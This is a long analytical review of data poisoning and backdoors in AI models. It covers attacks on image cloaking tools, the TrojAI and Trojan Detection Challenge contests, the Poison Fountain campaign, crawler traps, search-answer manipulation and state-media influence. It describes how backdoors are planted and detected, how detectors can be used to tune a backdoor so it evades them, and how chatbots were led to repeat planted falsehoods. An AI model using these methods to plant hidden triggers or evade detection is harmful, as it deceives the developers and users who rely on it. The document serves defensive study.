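Pleimling and colleagues found that removing the protection no longer requires a specialised program. They prompted ordinary image-editing models to remove noise from protected pictures, without giving them any information about the protection. This worked on six kinds of protection, including watermarks and defences against deepfakes. On pictures treated with Mist, a tool similar to Glaze, people preferred the results to LightShed's. That comparison did not include Glaze, and the latest Glaze may hold up better. Larger and newer models did better, so the protection is likely to get weaker as image generators improve.

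These researchers faced the usual problem of how to disclose an attack, but here the attack helps AI companies and imitators against artists. The LightShed team gives its code only to researchers who ask for it. Pleimling and colleagues told the makers of the affected tools and then published their code. LightShed's restriction may protect artists for a little while, but it can't do much more, because an ordinary image editor does a similar job.

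### Whether artists are worse off

The lab said in its original paper that Glaze would not stay ahead of attackers forever, and the Glaze Project tells users that the tool is not a permanent solution. Hanna Foerster, who led the LightShed work, still thinks artists need to hear that they are at risk.

False reassurance does harm only if it changes what people do. When Glaze fails, an artist who would have posted her pictures anyway loses only the time it took to run and a little image quality, but one who would have kept them offline has given imitators pictures they wouldn't otherwise have had. The second kind of artist is not rare. In the lab's survey, 53 per cent of those who posted work online had cut back or expected to because of AI. Ortiz told DevX that the tools allow her to post work, which is crucial for getting jobs.

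But of the artists who expected to cut back on posting their work online, 55 per cent thought it would significantly hurt their careers. A disguise that stops casual imitators for a year or two may be worthwhile for an artist who has to advertise to make a living, but it is a bad choice for one who expects it to protect her best work indefinitely.

### Adoption without a visible effect

Glaze and Nightshade were meant to be widely used, whereas in the other cases widespread use would have been a sign that publication had gone wrong. People downloaded Glaze 740,000 times in its first few months and Nightshade 250,000 times in five days. Zhao later counted five million downloads of Glaze in 21 months, and then almost seven million, according to the University of Chicago Magazine. DevX put Nightshade at more than 1.6 million. The last two figures add up to roughly the 8.8 million that the LightShed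 team gives for both programs in 2025.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many poisoned pictures artists have posted, since one artist may download every new version and another may never post a treated picture. Nobody has published a count of the Nightshade pictures in any large training dataset, though someone could presumably use LightShed to make one. There is also no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a commercial model. A company that found such damage would have little reason to announce it, and users would probably mistake a strange picture for an ordinary error. But image generators have kept improving since 2024, which makes widespread damage unlikely.

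The more modest aim was to raise the cost of training without permission. A security specialist told AI Business that what matters is how much extra complexity or cost the companies incur. Running a filter over every picture in a dataset of billions costs money, but companies already run several, and adding one more is unlikely to make licensing the cheaper option.

The lab has continued to maintain Glaze, and its website, Glaze Project's *Glaze and Nightshade*, now advertises version 2.2 as supporting new graphics cards. Nightshade seems to have received less attention. The newest version on the Nightshade team's *Download Nightshade* (2024) is a bug fix from April 2024, more than a year before LightShed.

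Releasing Glaze was easy to justify, since it harms only people who are trying to copy an artist, and its makers told users that it would not last. Releasing Nightshade is harder to justify. It could affect a large model only if many people used it, which required a public program, and that program gave Foerster and colleagues all the examples they needed to detect it. The developers with the most money can now protect themselves best, and any poison that still works will mostly reach those who don't know to look for it.

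## Backdoored models released for detection contests

Foerster and colleagues could train a program to recognise Nightshade because anyone can make Nightshade pictures. Researchers who look for backdoors in models lack a similar supply of examples because attackers don't reveal which models they have altered. If a researcher scans a thousand downloaded models and finds nothing, they can't tell whether the models were clean or the scanner missed the backdoors. Detection research therefore needs models with known backdoors, and contest organisers have been building these and giving many of them away.

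The main example is TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.) The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), counts 19,264 models built for it, roughly half of them with backdoors.

### How TrojAI ran its contests

TrojAI dealt with the case where a buyer receives a finished model from a contractor or a public website and never sees the training data. Research teams wrote programs that examine such a model and estimate the probability that it contains a backdoor. NIST tested these programs in a series of rounds. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones covered text, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models.

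NIST released about 8,800 of the models to the public as training sets and withheld the rest as test sets and "holdout" sets. Teams sent their detectors to NIST, which ran them on its own machines without an internet connection and returned the scores. This prevented people from solving the problem by hand. But a team could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so it might have tuned its detector to the test set by trial and error. NIST used the holdout sets to catch this.

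At first NIST scored detectors by cross-entropy. A detector that gives probability *p* to the correct answer for a model gets a penalty of −ln *p*, and its score is the average penalty over all models. Always guessing 0.5 scores 0.69, and the early target was half that. A confident mistake brings a large penalty, such as 4.6 for giving the correct answer a probability of 0.01. Teams responded by avoiding extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without improving their detectors. NIST later switched to AUROC, on which guessing scores 50 per cent. Anthropic's researchers also used AUROC for their probe.

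### Weight analysis

One way to detect a backdoor is to look for traces of it in the weights, without running the model. A typical method has four steps:

1. For each layer of the model, compute summary figures such as the largest, smallest and average weight and how widely the weights vary.
2. Do the same for many models already known to be clean or backdoored.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart by these figures.
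4. Compute the figures for the suspect model and give them to the classifier.

A backdoor can leave a trace in a model's weights. The last layer of an image classifier has a row of weights for each label. A backdoor that makes the model label any picture with a certain sticker "speed limit" has to work on pictures of all kinds, so the row for that label tends to have an unusually large sum. One TrojAI team looked for backdoors just by checking whether any row was an outlier.

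This approach is fast, but its accuracy varies. Another team's version scored 99 per cent on two rounds of malware detectors and 95 per cent on models that answer questions about a text. It scored only 72 per cent on a third malware round and 75 per cent on models that locate objects in pictures.

The classifier also became less accurate as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. A large model can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, none of which stands out. Large models also yield more summary figures, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from. The team warned that differences between model designs may explain part of the trend.

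### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from the behaviour to the cue. For an image classifier, the basic procedure is:

1. Take some clean pictures with one label, such as stop signs, and choose a different label, such as "speed limit".
2. Put the same random patch on all of them and calculate how each pixel of the patch should change to make the wrong label more likely.
3. Change the patch accordingly and repeat, while keeping it as small as possible.
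4. Do this for the other labels. If a very small patch can force one label on almost any picture, the model probably has a backdoor.

The last two steps make the method slow. In one object-detection round, existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model, and NIST allowed ten minutes. A team led from Purdue University cut the scanning time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising searches early. Its program scored 93 per cent on the later object-detection round where weight analysis had scored 75.

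Text is harder to search than pictures because a program can make a pixel slightly redder but can't make a word slightly different. The Purdue team's program therefore starts with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary, then adjusts the weights in small steps, gradually forcing the mixture towards a single word. The team's detectors scored 92 to 94 per cent on five rounds of text models in 2021 and 2022.

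Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" of the programme, especially for larger models, but they use the term loosely. Their results for it include a perfect score on game-playing agents by a method that measures how strongly each part of the agent's view affects its decisions. The team that built the method says it does not explicitly reconstruct a trigger.

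Both approaches produced false alarms. Models pick up faulty shortcuts from ordinary data, such as recognising cows partly by the grass around them. Trigger inversion may then find a patch of green that makes the model label other animals as cows, although nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues call these flaws "natural trojans" and note that an attacker could exploit them too. A buyer who only wants a safe model may therefore not care whether a flaw was planted, but one who wants to know whether a supplier is dishonest needs to find out.

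### Detectors that learned the contest

The hidden test sets were useful because they exposed overfitting. In an image round from February 2021, one team's early detectors did very well on the public training models but poorly on the hidden ones, because they had overfitted to peculiarities of the public models. Later versions did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones. The evaluators found no sign that teams had also tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

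Detectors from one round also tended to do badly on the next, even when both rounds used image classifiers. Some teams' detectors became more general over time, but adapting one from images to text still took a lot of work. Even a large contest covers very little of what an attacker could do. The evaluators estimated that the settings they could vary in the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million different models, and they had tested detectors on about 300.

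### Language models

TrojAI held two detection rounds on language models. Two teams scored 100 per cent in the first round, in April 2024. The backdoors in that round made a model reply to a trigger phrase with a fixed text. The models had learned both so thoroughly that, given only the first word of a trigger, they would often complete the rest, which exposed the backdoor.

The Purdue team's method, BAIT, looks for the backdoor's output rather than its trigger. Suppose the seed merchant's backdoor makes the gardening assistant reply with a fixed slogan. BAIT asks the assistant ordinary questions and supplies the first word of the answer, trying every word in the vocabulary. After most first words, the continuation depends on the question, but after the slogan's first word, the assistant is unusually likely to produce the second, then the third, whatever the question. BAIT reports a backdoor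 when it finds such a sequence. On 125 language models, including three that the team had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, BAIT scored 98 per cent on average, compared with 61 per cent for methods adapted from earlier work.

The merchant can avoid this by not using a slogan. For the October 2024 round, the organisers trained models to answer the user's question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented, related product. The models wrote a new advertisement for each question, so there was no fixed text to find. The final report lists 17 rounds in which trigger inversion gave acceptable results, not including the October round. April's perfect scores also came from a hidden test set of only 12 models, some clean and the rest with the easily found kind of backdoor.

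Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are a "security crisis" and that traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. That is strong language after only two detection rounds on small models. But even the October backdoor was not especially sophisticated, since it still used a fixed trigger phrase. A real attacker could use a topic instead, as the merchant does.

### Finding the trigger the attacker planted

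Knowing that a model has a backdoor is less useful than knowing what triggers it. The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 tested whether contestants could find the triggers in language models. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), which compares several of these contests, reports that the organisers hid 1,000 triggers in a single model, each producing a specific text. They gave the contestants the texts and asked for the triggers.

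Contestants found it easy to make the model produce the texts but almost impossible to recover the planted triggers. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a retrospective on the challenge, the best results came from a search program that repeatedly swaps words in a prompt, using calculations of which swaps should help. Its prompts produced the right text 98.7 per cent of the time, but they scored 0.167 on a 0-to-1 scale of resemblance to the real triggers. Random guesses scored 0.14 through accidental overlaps. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports similar figures for the leading contestants and questions whether anyone can recover such triggers from the output alone.

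A defender who finds a prompt of this kind has learned little, because a determined search can also find odd prompts that make a clean model misbehave. Blocking the prompt would not block the attacker's trigger. The contestants also knew what the backdoor made the model write, which a real defender does not know.

The results were better in a contest described in *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024). The organisers trained five copies of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with a secret string. Contestants had to find a string for each model that made its answers as harmful as possible. A separate model scored the answers, with lower scores meaning more harmful answers. The total score was 12.0 without triggers and −37.7 with the real ones. The best of the 12 valid entries scored −33.4 and the runner-up −29.7.

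The runner-up, Kryštof Mitka, recovered one of the five triggers exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark. The winning team mostly found other strings that worked. For one model, the team's string shared nothing with the planted trigger and produced worse answers than the trigger did.

Both relied on comparing the five models. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and training changes the lists for tokens that appear unusually often. Since all five models started from the same weights, the tokens whose lists differed most between models were probably parts of a trigger. For four of the models, the winners cut the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates, which reduced the number of possible five-token strings from about 3 × 10²² to fewer than a billion. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English,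 and Mitka also used this to fill in missing pieces of words.

Someone who downloads a suspicious model won't usually have four other versions of it with different backdoors. But they may have the original model it was built from, and comparing the two could show which tokens changed most. Reese and colleagues found detection much easier when such a reference was available. A harder problem is that the organisers poisoned a quarter of the training data to make the backdoors strong. Rando and colleagues point out that 5 per cent was enough in earlier work, and they don't know whether the winning methods would still work at that level. A trigger made of common words would presumably also be harder to detect.

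Newer contests use other kinds of model. In 2025 the European Space Agency ran a contest to find triggers in models that forecast several measurements over time.

### Removing a backdoor

A buyer who finds a backdoor may still want to keep the model. From 2024 TrojAI also ran rounds on removal, scored by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of the model's normal ability kept)

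If a treatment cuts the attack success rate from 80 to 20 per cent, it removes 0.75 of the attack. If it also cuts accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, it keeps 0.9 of the accuracy, and the fidelity is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. For a clean model, fidelity is just the fraction of accuracy kept.

In a snapshot of the language-model leaderboard from late 2024, the top entry had a fidelity of 0.52. This overstates its success, because a program that does nothing gets full marks on every clean model. NIST's example program scored 0.45. After the top entry's treatment, the backdoors still worked 66 per cent of the time. Another team got this down to 41 per cent, but its models then scored 25 per cent on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the same as guessing.

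Image classifiers were easier, and one method reached at least 0.94. It corrects the model's internal activations each time the model processes an image, so the backdoor stays in the weights. Reese and colleagues say that nobody can yet be certain a backdoor has been completely removed.

### A contest in evading detection

The organisers of the first Trojan Detection Challenge, in 2022, asked contestants to attack as well as defend. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) report results in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* for small image classifiers that the organisers had made harder to detect than usual. The rules on the contest website, *Trojan Detection Challenge*, allowed only five submissions on the hidden detection test.

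| Task | Best existing method | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Tell backdoored models from clean ones (AUROC) | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Name the label that the backdoor produces | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger in the picture (overlap) | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Detect backdoors that a contestant had designed to evade detection (AUROC) | 60.3% | 100% |

For the last task, contestants built backdoored models that recognise handwritten digits, and the organisers tested them with existing detectors. The best detector scored 94.1 per cent on standard backdoors but only 52.6 per cent on those made by a team from Nanjing. The organisers then used that team's method to build new models for a final round, in which two detection teams classified every model correctly.

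Mazeika and colleagues conclude that new detectors may still catch a backdoor that fools the existing ones. They were surprised by how well simple statistics from each layer's weights worked, and they call this good news for defenders because it suggests that it may be hard to plant a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the weights. But the models were tiny, and contestants in the main detection task had 1,000 labelled models made in the same way as the hidden ones, whereas a real attacker supplies no such examples.

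### Whether the releases help attackers

The organisers of the 2022 challenge compared their evasion task to "gain-of-function research", in which biologists make a germ more dangerous to study it. They argued that they had limited the task to toy models, that new defences generally follow new attacks, and that if undetectable backdoors are possible, defenders should know.

The released models pose little danger. Anyone can download the final-round models from the dataset page *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), but they only recognise digits. Most of TrojAI's models were also small and specialised, and its public training sets contained just 25 language models, some of them clean. The five Llama models from 2024 seem more dangerous, because they answer harmful requests when given a trigger. Rando and colleagues released them openly and asked contestants to use them only for research. They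 reasoned that a model of that size can provide little information about illegal activities that isn't easy to find online. They also published the triggers, so anyone who suspects that a model on a download site is one of the five can check by typing them in, and an attacker who wants a secret backdoor has to make his own.

Nor do the models teach him much about making one, since the methods used in the contests were mostly well known already.

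The detectors are more useful to an attacker than the models. An attacker can download several detectors, run them on his own backdoored model and keep changing it until none of them flags it. One TrojAI team showed that this kind of evasion is possible. It worked out why trigger inversion succeeds, then designed GRASP, a training method that produces backdoors trigger inversion doesn't find. The final report also analyses which properties of a backdoor made detectors fail. The test models are withheld to keep the scores valid, which doesn't prevent attackers from using the detectors in this way.

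However, the attacker has to release his model before he knows what detectors will exist next year. Artists who use Glaze have the same problem, but here it helps the defender, because an attacker can't update a model that a company has already downloaded. The company can scan it again whenever a better detector appears, although that won't undo any harm the model has already done.

Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor Rando and colleagues mention misuse of their models, but both wrote too soon after the contests for their silence to be good evidence that none occurred. Misuse of the detectors would be hard to notice, because the only sign that an attacker had tuned a model against them would be that the model passes.

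The benefit is also smaller than the organisers hoped. Rando and colleagues doubt that security contests do much to advance leading research, and TrojAI drew in fewer outside researchers than IARPA wanted. The contests did provide a fair measurement. A laboratory that builds both the backdoors and the detector can easily report a score near 100 per cent without learning how the detector would do on anyone else's models. TrojAI's hidden test sets exposed detectors that had only memorised the public models, and the 2023 challenge showed that a prompt which produces the attacker's text is rarely the trigger the attacker planted. That justifies releasing models like these, as long as the evasive ones stay as small as they were in 2022. It would not justify releasing a language model trained to evade every public detector, because a criminal could use it as it is.

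## Poison Fountain and other poisoning campaigns

Poison Fountain, an anonymous project that became public in January 2026, aims to poison other people's models, whereas researchers and contest organisers poison their own. It asks website owners to feed faulty text and code to the crawlers that gather AI training data. According to press reports, the 250-document study inspired the project, making this the most direct known link between a safety paper and a poisoning campaign.

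In a statement of purpose quoted by Futurism, the project's members agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species" and say they want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An unnamed insider told The Register, a technology news site, that the technology has spread too far for anyone to stop it, and said, "What's left is weapons."

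The same insider said the members work for major US AI companies, but nobody has confirmed this. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of online opposition to AI, describes Poison Fountain as a web service run by its developer. In February 2026 the developer opened a Reddit forum, r/PoisonFountain, and wrote 53.6 per cent of the posts whose author is known. By June the developer had announced 11 new versions of the program that generates the poison. The campaign seems to depend on very few people.

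A website owner joins by passing crawlers' requests on to the service, which generates a new page for each request. A commenter in atomic128's *Poison Fountain*, a January 2026 thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, warned that the owner's site will then publish whatever a stranger sends it.

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of these pages in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. They found at least one defect in 68 per cent of the pages they checked, with similar rates for text and code. Much of the code had faulty logic or misused real software libraries, and 41.8 per cent of the text stated an invented fact. The annotators found nothing wrong with the remaining third, so some of the pages may be useful training data.

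### The link to the 250-document study

The evidence that the study inspired the campaign is second-hand. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, a summary of The Register's report, says the project draws on research showing that a little malicious data can do serious damage, but doesn't name the research. *There reportedly is now a “Poison Fountain” that deliberately feed AI crawlers*, on the much smaller site The Backdash, names "the Anthropic paper". A commenter in the Hacker News thread, which originally linked to The Register's article, identified the paper by Souly and colleagues as the research behind the attack. These accounts agree, but they may all come from one article and its anonymous source.

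The study could have influenced the service, since it came out in October 2025 and Zhang and colleagues date the service's release to December. But opponents of AI already had the idea of poisoning. Artists had been using Nightshade since January 2024, and programmers had been feeding nonsense to crawlers since January 2025. The study's most likely contribution was to persuade people that a small amount of poison would be enough.

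### Whether the study supports the tactic

Published research on data poisoning mostly doesn't help Poison Fountain. Souly and colleagues repeated a single association, between a trigger and gibberish, in every poisoned document, while Poison Fountain has no trigger and spreads many different errors across many subjects.

Suppose a saboteur wants to ruin the gardening assistant's advice in general. He posts 200 pages, each with a different mistake, such as planting tomatoes in deep shade or watering cacti daily. The firm's two million documents include plenty of correct pages about tomatoes and cacti, which train the model against his mistakes. No correct pages counteracted the seed merchant's poison in this way, because no other document linked walled gardens to a rival's seed. A campaign like Poison Fountain therefore has to grow as datasets grow. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan's results on poison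 without a trigger also suggest this.

The organisers would also struggle to tell whether their poison had worked. Souly and colleagues could test theirs by typing in the trigger and looking for gibberish, but a model that writes a faulty program might have done so without being poisoned. The commenter who identified the paper asked how such varied poison could achieve any "specific measurable objective".

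Research on emergent misalignment offers a better argument for the tactic, because fine-tuning on insecure code made models behave badly on unrelated subjects. But insecure code made up at least a fifth of the fine-tuning data in those experiments, a far larger share than Poison Fountain could expect to reach in a web crawl. Developers also train models on programming tasks that a program can check, which penalises code that doesn't run but would do less about working code with a security hole.

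Some Hacker News commenters, including a critic of the project, expected that it would only make data more expensive to clean. It could do that even if no model learned any errors from the poisoned data.

### How much poison reaches the datasets

AI companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch or store. Common Crawl does, so Zhang and colleagues searched it for output from sites that Reddit users had said were serving poison or nonsense. They found the following in its crawls from January to June 2026:

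| Source | Pages captured | Distinct pages |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes, a crawler trap | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made crawler trap | 179 | 55 |
| Five other sites | 0 | 0 |

Common Crawl captured three of the five sites, all run by the tools' developers. An independent website serving Poison Fountain's output did not appear in the crawl. Another site blocked AI crawlers, which kept its poisoned pages out of the crawl. The researchers also found 4,353 distinct pages from the developer of Iocaine, another trap, on two sites that no Reddit post had disclosed.

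Captured pages must still get past a dataset's filters. When the researchers ran their own sample of Poison Fountain's text through three public filtering systems, the systems kept 0.1, 13.0 and 50.8 per cent of it. A system for filtering code kept 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0 per cent of real code. But that system takes its files from software repositories, not web pages, so the code result matters only if somebody uploads the poison to a repository, which one existing tool does automatically.

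Two methods suggested for filtering out Poison Fountain's text do not look promising. Several people on Hacker News had predicted that developers would filter out the poison easily, and one suggested measuring how statistically odd the text was, or asking a small language model whether it made sense. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for text from a cleaned web dataset, so a filter that removes unpredictable text would tend to remove the clean text before the poison. Six language models, given the same instructions as the human annotators, were poor at finding the defects. Their agreement with the humans ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.92.

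AI companies may have better filters, which outsiders can't test. They also have an easier option, which is to leave out the websites they can identify from a campaign's public recruiting.

### Traps that serve nonsense

A programmer known as Aaron built Nepenthes after Facebook's crawler made more than 30 million requests to his site, according to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*. When a crawler ignores a website's request to stay away, Nepenthes leads it into an endless maze of linked pages. It fills the pages with text from a Markov chain, a simple program that chooses each word based on what followed the preceding words in a sample text. Short stretches are plausible, but the text as a whole makes no sense.

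These traps are good at wasting a crawler's time. Zhang and colleagues ran a crawler on a copy of Iocaine and on an ordinary website with similar pages. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests, but it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit in the trap when the researchers stopped it after 1,500. A crawler with a sensible limit on requests per site would waste much less time.

The traps are weak as poison. No more than 6.7 per cent of the pages that the researchers generated with Nepenthes and Iocaine passed any of the three text filters, although two of the filters kept about two thirds of the blogger's captured pages. The researchers also searched part of FineWeb, a public dataset made from Common Crawl, and found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents. The nonsense looks a little like the gibberish in the 250-document study, but it has no trigger for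 the model to connect it with. This weakness hardly matters to a website owner whose main complaint is the cost of serving crawlers.

### Poisoned answers and poisoned models

Poisoning remains a small part of the opposition to AI. Zhang and colleagues identified 3,312 posts about anti-AI actions in 25 Reddit communities, and only 151 involved data poisoning, not counting most posts about Nightshade. They did not study the largest of the new groups, r/poisonai. The Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* says the group began in January 2026 and had 45,000 subscribers by the time of its best-known success. Its members post absurd stories as if they were news, hoping AI systems will repeat them.

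In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's search engine showed users an answer that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies, a story that members of r/poisonai had made up. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said its tool had been "deliberately tricked", and it fixed the result.

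This can happen without anyone poisoning training data. When a user asks a question, an AI search tool fetches web pages and gives them to the model to summarise, so the model can repeat false claims from a page that wasn't in its training data. If the gardening assistant could search the web, the seed merchant might influence its answers the day he put up a page, without waiting for the firm to train a new model. But his influence could end when the tool stopped fetching the page, while a backdoor would stay in the model's weights.

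Even so, people often describe such cases as data poisoning. One example is the title of an automatically written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026). In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier (2026) discussed a writer who had got ChatGPT and Google's AI tools to praise his hot-dog eating. A commenter who had tried something similar reported that fetched text took precedence over what the model had learned in training.

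A simple way to test whether a model learned a false claim in training is to ask it again with its search function off. If the claim persists, the model may have learned it in training. Dates help too, because a model can't have learned a story that appeared after its training ended. Taking the page down is a less reliable test, because the chatbot's scraper may have kept a copy (*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, 2026).

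Poisoning search results takes so little effort that companies do it for advertising. 404 Media reported that Hal Triedman, Tingwei Zhang and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell University could often sway AI research agents with a very short piece of user-written text. It also reported that the moderators of a Reddit group on biohacking banned new posts about peptides and hormone therapy because they believed sellers were planting posts for chatbots to find. Reddit removes some manipulation of this kind, but it told AdNews that it had not acted against r/poisonai because the group is "clearly satire" (*Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, 2026). DuckDuckGo's tool evidently did not detect the satire, though a human reader can.

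### Propaganda and state media

Governments have more text to spread than activists do. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). This tactic is now called "LLM grooming". In March NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of their answers.

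*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, reported a much lower figure. In April 2025 its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, asking each question in four separate sessions from each of two countries, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four cited a Pravda site, but the citation supported a false claim in only four of those. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones meant to get past safety filters, and for including in its figure some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

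The researchers attributed the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Nearly all the citations came in answers to very specific questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The researchers argued that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across many kinds of question.

Their criticisms of NewsGuard are fair, but the argument about data voids is weaker. A propagandist would do best to write about subjects nobody else covers, so successful grooming might also produce citations only on obscure questions. Ridl, a site about Russian affairs, similarly argues that the two studies are compatible. The data-void explanation also relies on the citations, but 17 of the 21 false answers did not use a Pravda link for support. Most of the false answers came from Gemini, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. The study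 doesn't establish where Gemini's errors came from.

Neither study can show that anyone poisoned a model. Both tested finished chatbots, and those in the second study could search the web, so a link to a Pravda page is evidence that the chatbot found the page but not that its developer trained it on one. Still, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites NewsGuard's figure as a reason for filtering Russian propaganda out of a new model's training data.

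The best evidence that political text has changed models through training comes from research on ordinary state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a public training dataset with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of the dataset's Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the matching text in the dataset.

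The researchers then gave an open model, Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 per cent of the time its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese news about the same subjects had a weaker effect. But the extra training used only the scripted articles, so the experiment does not show that 6,400 web pages would have the same effect when mixed with trillions of tokens of other text.

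Commercial models show signs of the same influence. When the researchers gave them the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, the models completed 3 to 10 per cent correctly, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data. Waight and colleagues report on the study's website that, in a blind comparison of answers to the same questions about China, human raters found the answer in Chinese more favourable than the one in English 75.3 per cent of the time. Text in Chinese may favour China for other reasons too, and the researchers say that none of their results is decisive alone. But the results support the same conclusion, including a comparison of 37 countries in which models gave more favourable answers about governments that control the press.

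Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional, so it isn't data poisoning. But it shows that a poisoner would need to repeat one consistent message, as state media do, and remove the text that would contradict it, as censors do. Poison Fountain's errors are inconsistent, and the web is full of corrections. Speakers of less common languages may be the most exposed, because there is less other text in their languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8 per cent of the web data in Uyghur.

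### Harm to deployed models

There is no public evidence that Poison Fountain or a crawler trap has damaged a deployed model. Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the output they collected. The recorded effects of activists' campaigns are false search answers and about 4,900 distinct pages in Common Crawl, all but 14 of them from crawler traps.

This lack of evidence is not very reassuring. Common Crawl's 14 pages reveal little about what was collected by AI companies' own crawlers, which the campaign targets. Poison Fountain generates a different page for every request, so nobody can find its output in a dataset by searching for copies. FineWeb, the only finished dataset the researchers searched, covers crawls only up to June 2025, before the campaign began. As with Nightshade, damage to a commercial model might never become public.

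Leading models have continued to improve at programming since January, which makes severe damage unlikely, but the improvement could hide a small loss. A controlled experiment would be more informative. Researchers could train two small models on the same data, with Poison Fountain's output added for only one of them, and compare their programming. By increasing the share of poison, they could also find how much it takes to do harm. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

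If the campaign does work, the largest companies may suffer least. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that these companies filter and review their data, while the specialised systems used by hospitals and banks often have fewer checks. When a Hacker News commenter objected that poisoners were only making models unsafe, another replied "Good", because people would stop trusting the models sooner. For that to happen without harm, people would have to notice the errors before relying on them.

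## Which attackers gain most from published results

How much a paper helps an attacker depends on what was stopping him before he read it. One study reportedly encouraged Poison Fountain's organisers, though they don't use its method. A dishonest data vendor could use far more of the same literature, because he already has a customer who will train on what he supplies, which activists lack.

For each kind of attacker, the table shows which of a poisoner's four needs was probably hardest to meet, which published result makes it easier, and what remains difficult.

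| Attacker | Main obstacle | Published result that lowers it | What stays hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activists and lone web authors | Access | 250 documents are enough for a simple backdoor | Passing filters; making a useful backdoor survive post-training |
| Criminals | Cost, compared with easier crimes | Backdoors can make coding agents leak passwords or run commands | Earning more than ordinary hacking does |
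| State agencies | Durability | An ordinary trigger survives post-training far better than a rare one | Predicting the effect on a much larger model; avoiding exposure |
| Data vendors and contractors | Concealment | Phantom Transfer and backdoors completed by clean data can pass inspection | Supplying enough of the dataset; guessing what else is in it |
| Insiders at AI companies | Concealment | Innocent-looking data can carry a hidden trait | Avoiding logs and colleagues; surviving later training |
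| Publishers of open datasets | Concealment | The same results as for vendors | Persuading developers to use the dataset |
| Publishers of open models | Durability | Preparing a model before release helps its backdoor survive fine-tuning | Keeping the model good enough to attract users |

### Web authors gain a reason to try

On one view, weak attackers gain most from publication, because skilled ones could have made the discoveries themselves. The 250-document study fits this view best, because anyone who can write a short program can produce documents like the ones Souly and colleagues used.

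The number is a poor guide to how much poison a web author would need for a useful backdoor. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor, for example, needed far more. When Anthropic announced the study, it also said that attackers would still have to design poison that resists post-training.

An attacker who plants text on the web also can't test it on the target model first. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), an analysis of threats to advanced AI systems, calls pretraining poisoning a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker can't control whether his text passes the filters, enters the training run or has the effect he wants. He may wait months for the next model. If his trigger then does nothing, he can't tell whether the crawler missed his text, a filter removed it or post-training undid its effect. Someone who writes fine-tuning data can test it on a small open model in much less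 time.

Banerjee and Aarne believe that one person, working alone, has poisoned a leading model. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. They say that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on this text, and that users could then get around the model's safety rules. But people bypass safety rules in many ways, so proving that this text was responsible would require comparing R1 with a model trained without it.

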